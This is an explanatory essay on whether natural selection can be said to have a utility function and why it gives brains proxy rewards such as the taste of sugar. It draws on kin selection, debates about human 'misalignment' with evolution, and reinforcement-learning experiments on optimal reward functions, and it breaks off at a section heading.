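# Evolution's utility function for human brains, and whether enhanced minds would keep human motives

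## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Natural selection produced the human brain, including a system that makes some things feel good and others bad. Most people enjoy food, warmth, sex, company and the respect of others, and most suffer from hunger, injury and isolation. A common claim in evolutionary biology, and lately in debates about artificial intelligence, is that this system took its present form because what felt good to human ancestors correlated with leaving descendants. Some writers borrow a term from economics and call reproductive success evolution's "utility function", meaning the quantity a decision-maker tries to maximize. Evolution makes no decisions, so the phrase can only mean that natural selection behaves as if it were maximizing some quantity. Biologists still dispute what that quantity is.

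The claim raises the question of whether enhanced minds would keep human motives. Enhancement, also called augmentation, is a change that raises a mind's cognitive ability well above what it would otherwise have been. It might leave a person's wants unchanged and help her satisfy them. It might also change her wants, either because she thinks better about them or because the procedure altered the parts of the brain that produce them. In any of these cases, the link between feeling good and leaving descendants, which contraception has already weakened, could weaken further or strengthen.

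Much of the recent interest comes from people who worry about advanced AI. Many of them make an argument that the blogger dynomight sets out in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*. The argument is that evolution selected people for reproduction, but people came to pursue what feels good, and birth rates fall in modern conditions, so whoever trains a mind toward an objective cannot count on the mind keeping it. Some of them also propose making human researchers more intelligent, as a safer route than building AI that outthinks them. According to *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, modestly enhanced people would have "essentially the same brain architecture, emotions, etc., as the rest of us". The two views are compatible, since people may have abandoned reproduction as a goal and still not be dangerous to one another, but the proposal requires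 enhanced people to keep ordinary human motives.

### Selection, fitness and kin

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides, in *Toward Mapping the Evolved Functional Organization of Mind and Brain*, describe natural selection as a feedback process without foresight. Organisms copy themselves, with occasional errors. Most errors damage the machinery that reproduction depends on, so their carriers leave fewer offspring and the errors disappear. The few that happen to improve the machinery spread, usually until the whole species carries them, and the next round of errors starts from the improved version.

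Fitness measures how successfully a gene or its carrier leaves copies in later generations, relative to rivals. A woman who raises three children has high fitness if her neighbours raise two and low fitness if they raise five. Her strength and health count only so far as they affect how many children she raises.

An adaptation is a feature that spread because it helped its carriers, or their relatives, reproduce better than the alternatives then present in the population. Many features are not adaptations. Bones are hard because hardness was useful, but their whiteness, as Tooby and Cosmides point out, comes from the color of calcium salts and has no benefit of its own. Other features spread by chance.

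Relatives come into the definition because they carry copies of the same genes. The biologist Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, worked out when selection favours a gene that makes its carrier help a relative at her own expense. Biologists now write the condition, Hamilton's rule, as

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the relative, both in offspring, and *r* is their relatedness: the fraction of genes that the relative is expected to share with the helper by common descent. It is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for first cousins.

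Suppose a woman carries a rare gene that inclines her to share food with her brother. Because she shares, she raises one fewer child and he raises three more. Then *rb* is ½ × 3, or 1.5, which is more than 1, so the gene spreads. Counting copies of the gene gives the same answer. Each of her children has an even chance of inheriting it, so raising one fewer means half a copy fewer on average. Her brother has an even chance of carrying the gene, and if he does, each of his three extra children has an even chance of inheriting it, so they add 3 × ½ × ½, or three quarters of a copy, on average. If she had shared with a first cousin instead, with the same effects, *rb* would have been 0.375 and the gene would have declined.

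Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, found five adoptions of orphans among 2,230 litters of wild red squirrels over 19 years. Females adopted only orphans that were their kin, and only where *rb* exceeded *c*. Orphans without kin nearby were not adopted. Five cases is a small sample, but they fit the rule, and a squirrel would not need any notion of relatedness or of descendants to behave this way.

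Hamilton called the wider quantity inclusive fitness. It is the number of offspring an individual has, with the effects of other people's help or harm removed, plus the individual's effects on other people's reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness. An uncle therefore gets no credit for nephews who would have existed without him. This calculation is exact only if each individual's effects add up. The philosopher Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, argues that this is unlikely to be exactly true in real populations, though it is approximately true when selection is weak. According to van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, biologists agree that the classical version of the rule holds where fitness effects are linear and independent of one another, but disagree about how far it extends beyond that. Even as an approximation, inclusive fitness explains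 why a brain shaped by selection might contain love for a sister as well as for a son.

### Ancestral conditions, reward and proxies

Adaptations are suited to the range of past conditions in which selection favoured them, called their ancestral environment. For much of human psychology, Tooby and Cosmides identify this environment with the life of hunter-gatherers in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended roughly twelve thousand years ago, and of earlier ancestors. They argue that the few thousand years since then are too short for selection to have built complex mental machinery suited to farms and cities. Their example is a baby in a suburb who cries when her parents leave her alone in the dark. There are no hyenas nearby, but crying protected infants in places where there were predators.

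They also warn that "function" in biology means only how a feature caused its own spread in ancestral conditions, which has no connection with whether the feature is healthy, moral or good for the person who has it.

The claim concerns the brain's reward function, the largely inherited rule by which it scores its situations and thoughts as good or bad. Psychologists usually define a reward by its effect on behaviour, as something an animal approaches. *Neuroethology of reward and decision making* (Watson and Platt, 2008) adds an evolutionary interpretation, in which rewards are near-term goals that tend to improve an animal's survival and mating success when it attains them. Such goals are proxies for fitness. Sweetness, sex and status, for example, correlated with fitness in ancestral conditions but are not fitness itself.

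The word "tend" limits the claim to averages over many lives and generations. A few ancestors who died climbing for honey would not refute it, and it implies very little about conditions that no ancestral population ever met.

### The example of sweet taste

Sugar contains calories, so sweetness is an easily detected chemical sign of usable energy. *The Human Sweet Tooth* (Reed and McDaniel, 2006) explains that sweetness was also a sign of safety, because sweet things are rarely poisonous in nature. Natural sweet foods were mostly fruit, plus some honey. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* explains that a strong liking for sweet food and eating it promptly were advantageous because food was often scarce, fruit would not keep, and others might eat it first.

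People do not have to learn to like sweetness. Newborn babies look content when they taste something sweet. According to *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight*, all primates share the preference, which suggests that the trait's ancestral environment extends back to well before humans existed.

The scoring is flexible. Reed and McDaniel report that the preference for sweetness rises when less glucose is available in the blood, and that it fades during adolescence. It also varies between people. Some like a solution better the sweeter it gets, up to a plateau, while others reach a point where it becomes too sweet. *Understanding the Determinants of Sweet Liking* cites twin studies in which inheritance accounts for between 27 and 41 percent of such differences. That figure doesn't explain why nearly everyone likes sugar.

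Modern chemistry has broken the old associations in several ways. Ethylene glycol, used as antifreeze, is sweet but poisonous, and it kills many dogs. Artificial sweeteners taste sweet but have few or no calories. Refined sugar supplies calories to people who already get enough, and obesity and diabetes are among the results. Americans consume an average of 17 teaspoons of added sugar a day, while the American Heart Association advises at most nine for men and six for women and children. In Britain, only 9 percent of children and 19 percent of adults keep within the recommended intake, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*.

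These harms to health need not reduce fitness. Someone who develops diabetes at sixty, when their children are already grown, does not have fewer children as a result. In one study that *Assessing the influence of preconception diet on female fertility* reviews, women who had more than seven sugar-sweetened drinks a week conceived at 0.81 times the rate of women who had none (95 percent confidence interval 0.70 to 0.94). For men who had seven or more, *Sweet Drinks, Sour Consequences* gives a ratio of 0.78 (0.63 to 0.96). These results only weakly support the idea that sugar now lowers fitness, because the studies are observational and heavy soda drinkers differ from abstainers in other ways. The link among women also disappeared for sweetened fruit juice and energy drinks considered alone, which is hard to explain if sugar is the cause. And a couple who take longer to conceive may still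 have the two children they wanted. Sweetness is clearly no longer a good guide to what is healthy, and it has probably lost most of its old value to fitness, but whether it now does net damage to fitness is uncertain.

People's sense of taste has hardly responded to diets with too many calories and too few micronutrients. *Adaptation Executors* observes that if taste buds worked to maximize fitness, people on such diets would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. A degree in nutrition doesn't make cake taste bad either, though it may well change how much cake the graduate eats.

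### From selection to action, and what enhancement could change

Between natural selection and a person eating cake lie three links, and each can slip separately.

Selection acts on the reward function only across generations, through who leaves descendants. It does not correct a reward that has become misleading during an individual's life. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes such arrangements as two nested levels of optimization, in which a slow outer test such as reproductive fitness trains and constrains a fast inner learner that may be misguided.

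The reward function, in turn, shapes learned desires, the particular things that a person comes to want over a lifetime. A child who tastes ice cream and enjoys it comes to want ice cream specifically, though no gene specifies that desire. Surroundings strongly affect what people learn to want. Reed and McDaniel mention that Iranian children in cities prefer much sweeter tea than children in the countryside. The two groups presumably have much the same inherited liking for sweetness but have learned different habits.

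Desires and thought together produce action. The essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of a man who opens his fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese. His hunger came from evolution, but he used thought to work out that opening the fridge would get him food. Thought can also set one desire against another, as when someone who loves sugar refuses dessert to protect her teeth. And it can serve a desire in ways our ancestors couldn't, such as by building a sugar refinery.

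A person's motivational structure consists of the reward function, the learning process, the learned desires and the capacity to reflect on them. It counts as the same structure if these parts work as before, even if particular desires have changed, as they do in any life. Enhancement could turn out in three ways.

An enhanced person might keep both her structure and her desires. She still loves pastry, her children and being right, and has become much better at satisfying those desires. Or her structure might stay the same while her desires change. Sugar still tastes as good to her, but she now follows the medical literature with ease, imagines her old age more vividly, and has come to want a plainer diet. Or the enhancement might change the structure itself. Reed and McDaniel identify two genes for the sweet receptor, and a procedure that disabled them, or damped the brain's response to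 the receptor's signal, would remove her pleasure in sugar.

An observer who watches only what she eats could not tell the altered structure from the changed desires, because she turns down the cake in both cases. But if she still enjoys sugar, she can later relapse or be persuaded by a better argument, and she understands from her own experience why other people want it. Her reproductive fitness is a separate matter. Even if she keeps every desire she had, she may have fewer children than her unenhanced neighbours if her new ability mostly gives her better ways to enjoy sex without having children.

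## Whether evolution has a utility function

A process without foresight can behave as if it were maximizing or minimizing something. A marble in a bowl rolls to the lowest point, so anyone who knows the shape of the bowl can predict where the marble will stop. This prediction is informative because height is defined independently of where marbles go. If "height" just meant "whatever marbles end up minimizing", the prediction would be true wherever the marble stopped.

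A utility function for evolution has to meet the same standard. Biologists must be able to measure the quantity separately from the outcome, and selection must reliably increase it, or at least settle where it is highest.

### Where the description fails

The best-known attempt is the biologist Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection". *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner 2017) explains that, according to the theorem, the part of the change in average fitness caused by natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population has one offspring each, the other half has three each, and offspring inherit their parents' fertility exactly. The average is two. In the next generation, three quarters belong to the more fertile type, so the average rises to 2.5, a gain of 25 percent. Relative to the old average, the two types had fitnesses of 0.5 and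 1.5, which have a variance of 0.25, equal to the gain. Because variance is never negative, selection by itself never lowers average fitness.

Average fitness can still fall, because the success of one type can make conditions worse for everybody. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, borrows a textbook example about bushes. Some bushes evolve a trunk, shade their neighbours and take their water, and these trees replace the bushes. But a trunk uses energy that used to go into fruit. Once every plant is a tree, they shade one another and leave fewer offspring than the bushes did. Fisher's theorem leaves out such losses, which he treated separately as "deterioration of the environment".

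Gardner thinks the theorem is important because it leaves them out, isolating the part of evolution that produces adaptation and so identifying what organisms appear designed to do. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, is more sceptical. He distinguishes claims about a population's average from claims about individuals, and claims about the direction of change from claims about where change stops, and he doubts that theory alone can guarantee any of them. In Moran's 1964 model, where selection acts on two places in the genome, average fitness declines although no other force is at work, because sexual reproduction breaks up the combinations that made the parents fit. Sickle-cell anaemia is a real-life case. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause the anaemia. Where malaria is common, selection therefore keeps both versions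 of the gene in circulation, and many people are always born without the best combination. Birch recommends looking for maximization principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

Chance weakens the description further. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a new gene that gives its carrier a 1 percent advantage in a large population has only about a 2 percent chance of spreading. It usually disappears because its first few carriers happen not to pass it on. Many genes with no effect on fitness also spread by luck, which is called drift. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* lists the molecular studies of the 1960s among the findings that undermined the picture of evolution as mainly a fitness optimizer.

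Conditions also change. In England, most peppered moths were pale until factory soot blackened some cities and made dark moths harder for birds to see. Dark moths then spread there, and the pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. And selection acts on several levels at once. In maize, some chromosomes carry structures called knobs that get them into more than half of the eggs, so a knob can spread without helping the plant.

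The maximizing description is still useful. Biologists who assume that an animal's behaviour is close to optimal make good predictions often enough to keep doing so, and Gardner notes that when a prediction fails badly, they have usually misunderstood something about the animal. In his work on inclusive fitness, Birch argues that the approximation is best justified for complex adaptations that selection built through many small improvements, and the human reward system is presumably one of these.

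### What the quantity might be

The three most common candidates for evolution's utility function measure different things. Relative gene frequency is one gene version's share of all the versions that could occupy the same place in the genome. Inclusive fitness measures an individual's effects on its own reproduction and that of its relatives. Total numbers, or persistence, measure the success of a whole species.

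Of the three, relative gene frequency is closest to what natural selection does, almost by definition, because selection is the change in gene frequencies caused by differences in reproduction. For the same reason, saying that evolution "maximizes the frequency of whichever genes become more frequent" tells us nothing about a particular species, such as a moth. Inclusive fitness is more informative because a biologist can estimate costs, benefits and relatedness before knowing which gene will spread.

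Biologists still dispute whether inclusive fitness is exactly the right quantity for individuals. *The Strategic Reference Gene* (2018) finds Hamilton's version problematic as a general answer and proposes a redefinition based on what best serves the majority of an organism's genome. Fromhage and colleagues have since proposed replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which adds in the help and harm an individual receives from others. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend the original. They discuss a species that breeds only in pairs, where one partner reproduces, the other helps, and the pair raises two young. If the calculation removes all the help the breeder received, she scores zero and her helper scores 2*r*, which would imply that everyone does better by helping. Both sides reject that answer. Wild and West argue that it comes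 from misreading Hamilton, whose calculation removes only the help that differs from the population's average.

In a more distant proposal, *Redefining Fitness*, Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025) argue that selection maximizes information in the long run, meaning how much a population's make-up reveals about the statistics of its environment. They reach this result by averaging growth over many past environments.

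### Two genes

A thought experiment separates the candidate utility functions better than definitions do. In a 2023 debate under Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an essay on what human evolution implies for AI, the pseudonymous commenter TekhneMakre imagined two genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce a little more than others, but every copy of A makes the whole species reproduce a little less. Gene B does the reverse, putting its carriers at a disadvantage but helping the whole species reproduce.

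TekhneMakre gave no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. In a population of 1,000 that reproduces asexually, offspring are copies of their parent, and 200 individuals carry gene A. If *p* is the share of carriers, non-carriers leave 1 − 0.8*p* offspring on average, and carriers leave 0.4 more. In the first generation, non-carriers therefore leave 0.84 offspring each and carriers 1.24. In a separate population of the same size with gene B, non-carriers leave 1 + 0.8*p* offspring on average, and carriers leave 0.4 fewer. These effects are much larger than "a little" so that the result shows up quickly.

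| Generation | Share with A | Carriers of A | Population with A present | Share with B | Population with B present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 27% | 248 | 920 | 14% | 1,080 |
| 2 | 36% | 294 | 821 | 9% | 1,141 |
| 3 | 47% | 327 | 703 | 6% | 1,184 |
| 4 | 59% | 336 | 572 | 4% | 1,213 |
| 5 | 71% | 313 | 438 | 2% | 1,232 |

Gene A takes over while the population collapses. Gene B dwindles, although a population in which everyone carried it would grow by 40 percent a generation. If evolution maximized a species' numbers or survival, A would disappear and B would spread, so the example is strong evidence against that idea. It also counts against the idea that evolution simply maximizes the number of gene copies. The number of A carriers falls after the fourth generation, but selection still favours A because non-carriers are disappearing faster.

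Relative frequency fits both results. So does inclusive fitness, as long as A harms everyone equally. A carrier gains 0.4 offspring, and her gene harms her relatives no more than it harms strangers, so the balance favours A. Separating the two candidates requires a gene like the maize knobs, which can become more common even when it somewhat lowers the inclusive fitness of the plants that carry it. Relative frequency predicts that outcome, but inclusive fitness, calculated for the whole plant, does not.

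Cannell replied that species replicate too. A gene as harmful as A might ruin its own population, and over time this favours lineages with defences against such genes. Organisms do have defences against transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. TekhneMakre accepted that selection between groups exists but held that selection among genes within a population produces nearly all of evolution's results. One reason to agree is that A rises in the table from a fifth to nearly three quarters of the population in five generations, whereas selection between species is slower because it requires whole species to die out or split.

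### Cannell's argument from human numbers

Cannell argues against a warning to people who train AI, which dynomight and others draw from human evolution. In the version by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, people became clever enough to pursue fitness deliberately but invented condoms instead.

Cannell answers that all that matters is how well humans score on evolution's utility function, which he takes to be something like the number of copies of human genes. He estimates that humans have more than 10,000 times as many as a typical great ape species. That estimate is about right, since there are roughly eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Human brains made most of the modern world while pursuing their own goals, and that world is full of human genes. Cannell therefore argues that however far those goals differ from fitness, the difference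 has lowered the score very little. He doesn't count childless individuals as evidence of failure, because in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals ever breed. He would count extinction as real failure, but he knows of no ruins left by earlier species that became too intelligent to reproduce.

The missing ruins are only weak evidence that intelligent species rarely go wrong. Only one lineage on Earth is known to have built cities, and it couldn't be discussing the question if it had died out. One comment in the debate pointed out that ruins might also be missing because intelligence is rare, even if intelligent species often go wrong.

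TekhneMakre's main objection is that Cannell chose the measure after seeing the result. Anyone can run a long search, pick out its most extreme product, and claim that product was the goal all along. By this method, no process would ever count as having produced a mind with the wrong goals. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre adds that people built farms and hospitals for their own reasons. The technology that fed and healed people also increased the amount of human DNA, but this doesn't show that anyone was aiming for that increase.

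One participant in the debate proposed measuring evolutionary success by a species' total body mass, and observed that cattle then score higher than humans because humans breed them for food. Cattle's success by this measure is no reason to think that their desires follow their fitness unusually well.

Cannell argues that the exact measure does not matter, because humans score high on any reasonable one, and a measure on which they fail must be the wrong one. He does not require a score near the maximum. A man with $100 billion owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, and nobody says he failed to get rich. Cannell also argues that forecasts that people will someday give up DNA altogether, for instance by becoming computer simulations, are not evidence about what evolution has achieved.

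This answer is partly right. Anyone who claims that a clever product of selection will promptly wipe out whatever selection was favouring has to explain why there are eight billion people. But "any reasonable measure" is too strong, because it excludes relative frequency, the measure that the two-gene example supports. The shares of a gene's rival versions always add up to 100 percent, whether the population is ten thousand or eight billion, so a species as a whole cannot score high or low on relative frequency. History also doesn't settle which growth measure to use. Another commenter noted that it fits selection for copies of literal DNA exactly as well as selection for the same information in any medium, yet a future of computer simulations would be a success by one of those measures and a failure by the other.

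### Sotala's argument that fitness is not the target

Cannell thinks evolution hit its target, but Sotala denies that fitness was the target. Sotala imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour, where one gene has a light and a dark version. Thirty-six moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all the moths with two light copies reproduce, along with three quarters of the mixed group and half of those with two dark copies. Each chosen moth contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation. The light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

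The breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to say that she was optimizing for fitness. The fitness figures measure how strongly she favoured pale moths. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting, so Sotala concludes that natural selection also optimizes for traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it does so. The paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* reaches a similar view after examining four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness. It argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each definition, which is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without using the word "fitness".

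The traits that selection favours keep changing, sometimes into their opposites. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, and they spread by killing competitors. Once all the survivors are immune, the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless, so selection removes it too. Toxin-producing bacteria can then invade again, because the population has neither.

Sotala applies this to people. Selection favoured wanting sex, wanting children, wanting to protect children and much else, and people still want these things. Desire for sex alone was never enough, because an infant dies without care. Hunter-gatherers also limited their families, often by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. On this view, modern people who have few children are weighing the same desires as their ancestors in new circumstances, rather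 than abandoning a goal. Gwern objects that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already borne the burdens and dangers of pregnancy.

The most careful reply to the main argument comes from the commenter leogao, who grants that no single trait is the target but denies that evolution picks traits arbitrarily. The breeder chooses a colour, and pale moths have high fitness because of her choice. In the wild the order is reversed: soot and birds determine which moths survive to reproduce, and the colour of the population follows. Someone who knows this can predict that dark moths will spread in a sooty city, but knowing only that selection used to favour pale moths would lead to the wrong prediction. Survival and reproduction therefore describe what stayed constant as the favoured colour changed better than any list of colours does.

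leogao compares AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. A tactic that wins early in training may stop winning once the opponents adapt, yet the training rewards winning throughout. Sotala answers that AlphaGo's training pushed it toward winning positions the whole time, whereas selection gave human minds a mixture of desires, only some of which concern offspring. That seems right about human minds, but it is a point about what selection produced, and leogao's was about how selection chooses. A comment under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* joins the two. Selecting for fitness always means selecting for particular things that happen to go with it at the time, and evolution had no other way to do it.

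By the end of the exchange, Sotala and Gwern largely agree about people. Sotala accepts that a desire selection favoured for its effect on fitness will persist after that effect disappears, but he rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour has become unrecognizable. Gwern's counterexample is sperm donation, which lets a man have hundreds of children at almost no cost, yet hardly any men pursue it. Sotala replies that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so selection never favoured wanting to use one. Both assume that ordinary men do not aim to have as many children as possible.

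### Shaped by reproduction, without reproduction as a goal

The debate with Cannell changed TekhneMakre's mind about the wording. He had argued that humans are misaligned with evolution, meaning that they pursue something other than evolution's goal, but he came to think that evolution has no goal. He compared it to a program that searches for computer-chip layouts with short delays, which finds excellent layouts but has no preferences about how the future goes. He proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another. Cannell continued to call evolution an optimizer because it moves populations in a consistent direction. They disagree mostly about how much the term "utility function" should imply.

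Variants of the human reward function tended to spread when, under the conditions of the time, they led their carriers and their carriers' kin to leave more descendants than other variants did. This historical claim is defensible, and it is enough to explain why sugar tastes good and why a child's crying is hard to ignore. It does not require that any brain ever had the goal of leaving descendants, let alone of enlarging its genes' share of the next generation. Many people do want children, and selection presumably favoured that desire, but it is one motive among others, such as hunger, pride and curiosity, and does not control them. If a woman became far more intelligent and examined her own motives, she would find these desires but no underlying instruction to reproduce.

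## Why selection gives brains proxy goals

Evolutionary success consists of having successful descendants, yet people also get utility from other things, such as sugar. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue that this is because people understand the world too poorly to pursue descendants directly. Computer scientists who study artificial learners have reached much the same conclusion. Both accounts imply that the best goals for a brain depend on how limited the brain is.

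### The optimal reward problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward. Normally a programmer decides what counts as reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the reward function as something to search for. They choose a learner, a measure of fitness and a range of environments, and look for the reward function under which that learner achieves the highest fitness on average. In a longer treatment, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as a formula. In slightly simplified notation it is

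*r*∗ = arg max over *r* ∈ *R* of 𝔼[*F*(*h*)], with *M* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *M*⟩

*A* is the learner, including its memory and its method of learning. *R* is the set of reward functions it could have, and *r* is any one of them. *P* is a probability distribution over environments, and *M* is an environment drawn at random from *P*. ⟨*A*(*r*), *M*⟩ is the learner living its life in *M* with reward function *r*, and *h* is the resulting history of everything it observes and does. *F* converts *h* into a fitness score, such as the number of children raised. 𝔼 is the average over chance, both in which environment the learner gets and in what happens to it there. "Arg max" picks out the reward function with the highest average fitness, which is the optimal reward function, *r*∗.

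The learner tries to maximize only *r* and has no access to *F*. The learner's search for reward is therefore nested inside the search for a reward function, like the fast inner learner and the slow outer test in Gwern's description of evolution. Singh and colleagues expected the outer search to capture what stays constant across environments, such as the fact that food nourishes, and the inner search to capture local details, such as where the food is.

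One member of *R* is a reward function that gives a reward exactly when fitness increases. The optimal reward function is the best in *R*, so it must do at least as well as this one. That follows from the definition, so we can't learn anything about brains from it. We can only find out by experiment whether some other reward function does better, and what it looks like.

### The hungry-thirsty experiment

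The 2009 experiment took place in a simulated six-by-six grid, with barriers dividing it into four rooms. Each environment had food in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied between environments. The learner could move, eat or drink. Eating relieved its hunger for one time step. Drinking relieved its thirst for longer, with a 10 percent chance at each step that thirst would return. While the learner was thirsty, its attempts to eat failed.

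Fitness was the number of time steps, out of a lifetime of 75,000, when the learner was not hungry. Water did not directly increase fitness.

The learner kept a running estimate, for each situation and action, of how much reward would follow. It usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally took a random one. It could notice whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, which gives four combinations, and a reward function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions. The best one was:

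| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward based only on fitness would have the same value across each row, since thirst is not part of the fitness score. The best reward function instead makes thirst slightly unpleasant. The learner is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most, and in that row thirst lowers the reward by 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalized thirst.

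The size of the penalty strongly affected fitness, which peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell on both sides. Some reward functions kept the learner free of thirst much more of the time, but they made drinking so attractive that the learner ate too little. A good proxy here has to track something useful and have the right strength relative to the other rewards.

With enough time, the learner would have discovered without help that drinking leads to eating. Singh and colleagues note that a learner of this kind, with unlimited time in a stable world, would eventually reach the behaviour that maximizes fitness even if its only reward were fitness. But early mistakes reduce the total fitness it achieves over its lifetime. A reward for relieving thirst gives the learner useful feedback when it drinks, before it has found its way back to the food.

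A companion experiment produced something like curiosity. The world contained two boxes, and food was available only for one step after a box opened. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the learner could gain no fitness during that time. The best reward function gave a smaller penalty for being hungry with a half-open box (−0.01) than for other hungry situations (−0.05). Learners with this function spent the foodless half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Learners rewarded only for eating had to start learning about the boxes at that point.

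These results show that a search which counts only meals can favour a reward for something else. That makes it easier to understand why children play and why monkeys work for hours at mechanical puzzles without being fed for it, though it doesn't establish that human curiosity evolved this way. Fitness in these worlds was unusually easy to learn from because it rose immediately and often, whereas a human parent waits years to find out whether a child will survive to have children.

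### Evaluations that evolve

Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through reward functions. In 1991 Ackley and Littman had already used simulated selection to search for them, in a world of plants, carnivores, walls and trees that served as shelter. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) describe and rebuild the design in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. Each creature inherits two small neural networks. The action network chooses where to move and changes with experience. The evaluation network rates how good the present situation is, and its settings stay fixed for life.

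A creature becomes more likely to repeat what it just did if the evaluation network rates its present situation above the previous one, and less likely if the rating has fallen. A creature that inherited a high rating for nearby carnivores would therefore learn to approach them, and would probably die before passing that rating on to offspring.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each design, stopping a trial when the last creature died or after 2,000 steps. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average. Those that only learned lasted 1,015, and those that only evolved lasted 837, which was worse than the 864 steps of creatures that moved at random. Inheritance helped only in combination with learning, and then by only 60 steps. The comparison also can't isolate the value of evolved evaluations, because the creatures inherited the starting state of their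 action networks too.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that Ackley and Littman had made the evaluator's job fairly simple. Its inputs included the creature's health and energy, the two quantities that determined which creatures died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy gave their own agents a harder problem, with sixteen possible states of the world and no indication of which features affected fitness. In some of their simulations, populations still evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to improve fitness. These evaluations were systematically distorted, but the distortions often improved behaviour. Correcting them to match the true fitness of each state could therefore have left an agent worse off.

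### Rewards that make up for limits

A bounded agent is a learner or planner with limited foresight, memory, knowledge or computation. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested whether a different reward can make up for such limits. They varied a limit and searched for the best reward at each level. They wrote about a designer and a robot, but noted that evolution can take the designer's place.

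The agent was a simulated bird in a small world with three dead-end corridors. A worm sat at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The designer's goal was to maximize the number of worms eaten. In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, from zero to nine. From the worst starting point, only a plan of at least eight steps would include the reward for eating.

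The researchers compared a reward based only on eating with one that combined eating and novelty. The novelty part was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. It is zero after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.9 after ten.

With no foresight, both birds moved at random, so the reward made no difference. With eight or more steps of foresight, the reward for eating alone was already optimal. Between these extremes, the novelty reward helped a great deal because it kept a bird looking in new places when the bird was too far from the worm to plan a route. In some cases, it helped as much as two or more extra steps of foresight.

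In a second experiment, the bird could plan any distance ahead, but it could see the worm only when standing on it and could not remember which corridors it had checked. When rewarded only for eating, it ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps because it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. A bird that moved at random ate about 6 per 1,000 steps. With the best reward function, the forgetful bird ate about 75, compared with about 115 for a bird that could remember where it had looked. Changing the reward therefore recovered roughly two thirds of what the bird lost by forgetting, without improving its beliefs about worms.

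That reward function gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. Repeating an action after a gap of ten steps therefore earned about six times as much reward as a meal. Anyone who inferred the designer's goal from what the bird found most rewarding would conclude that the designer had built it to explore.

Some limits are best offset by a penalty. In another world, the bird could not tell two dark squares apart. It wasted time going in and out of the dark room on the same side because it expected that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward function penalized places where the bird's predictions kept failing, much like a dislike of confusing places. With this penalty, the bird took the long way round, and the number of worms rose from about 14 to 90 per 1,000 steps.

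Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. They demonstrated this for foresight in one small world but have not proved it in general. If the conjecture holds, proxies are useful because agents are limited, and a proxy chosen for one set of limits can become a burden when those limits change. Sorg and colleagues did not test this, but if the forgetful bird were given a memory and kept the same reward function, its strongest incentive would still be to do whatever it hadn't done lately, so it would probably pass up worms it could now find.

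### What the economists add

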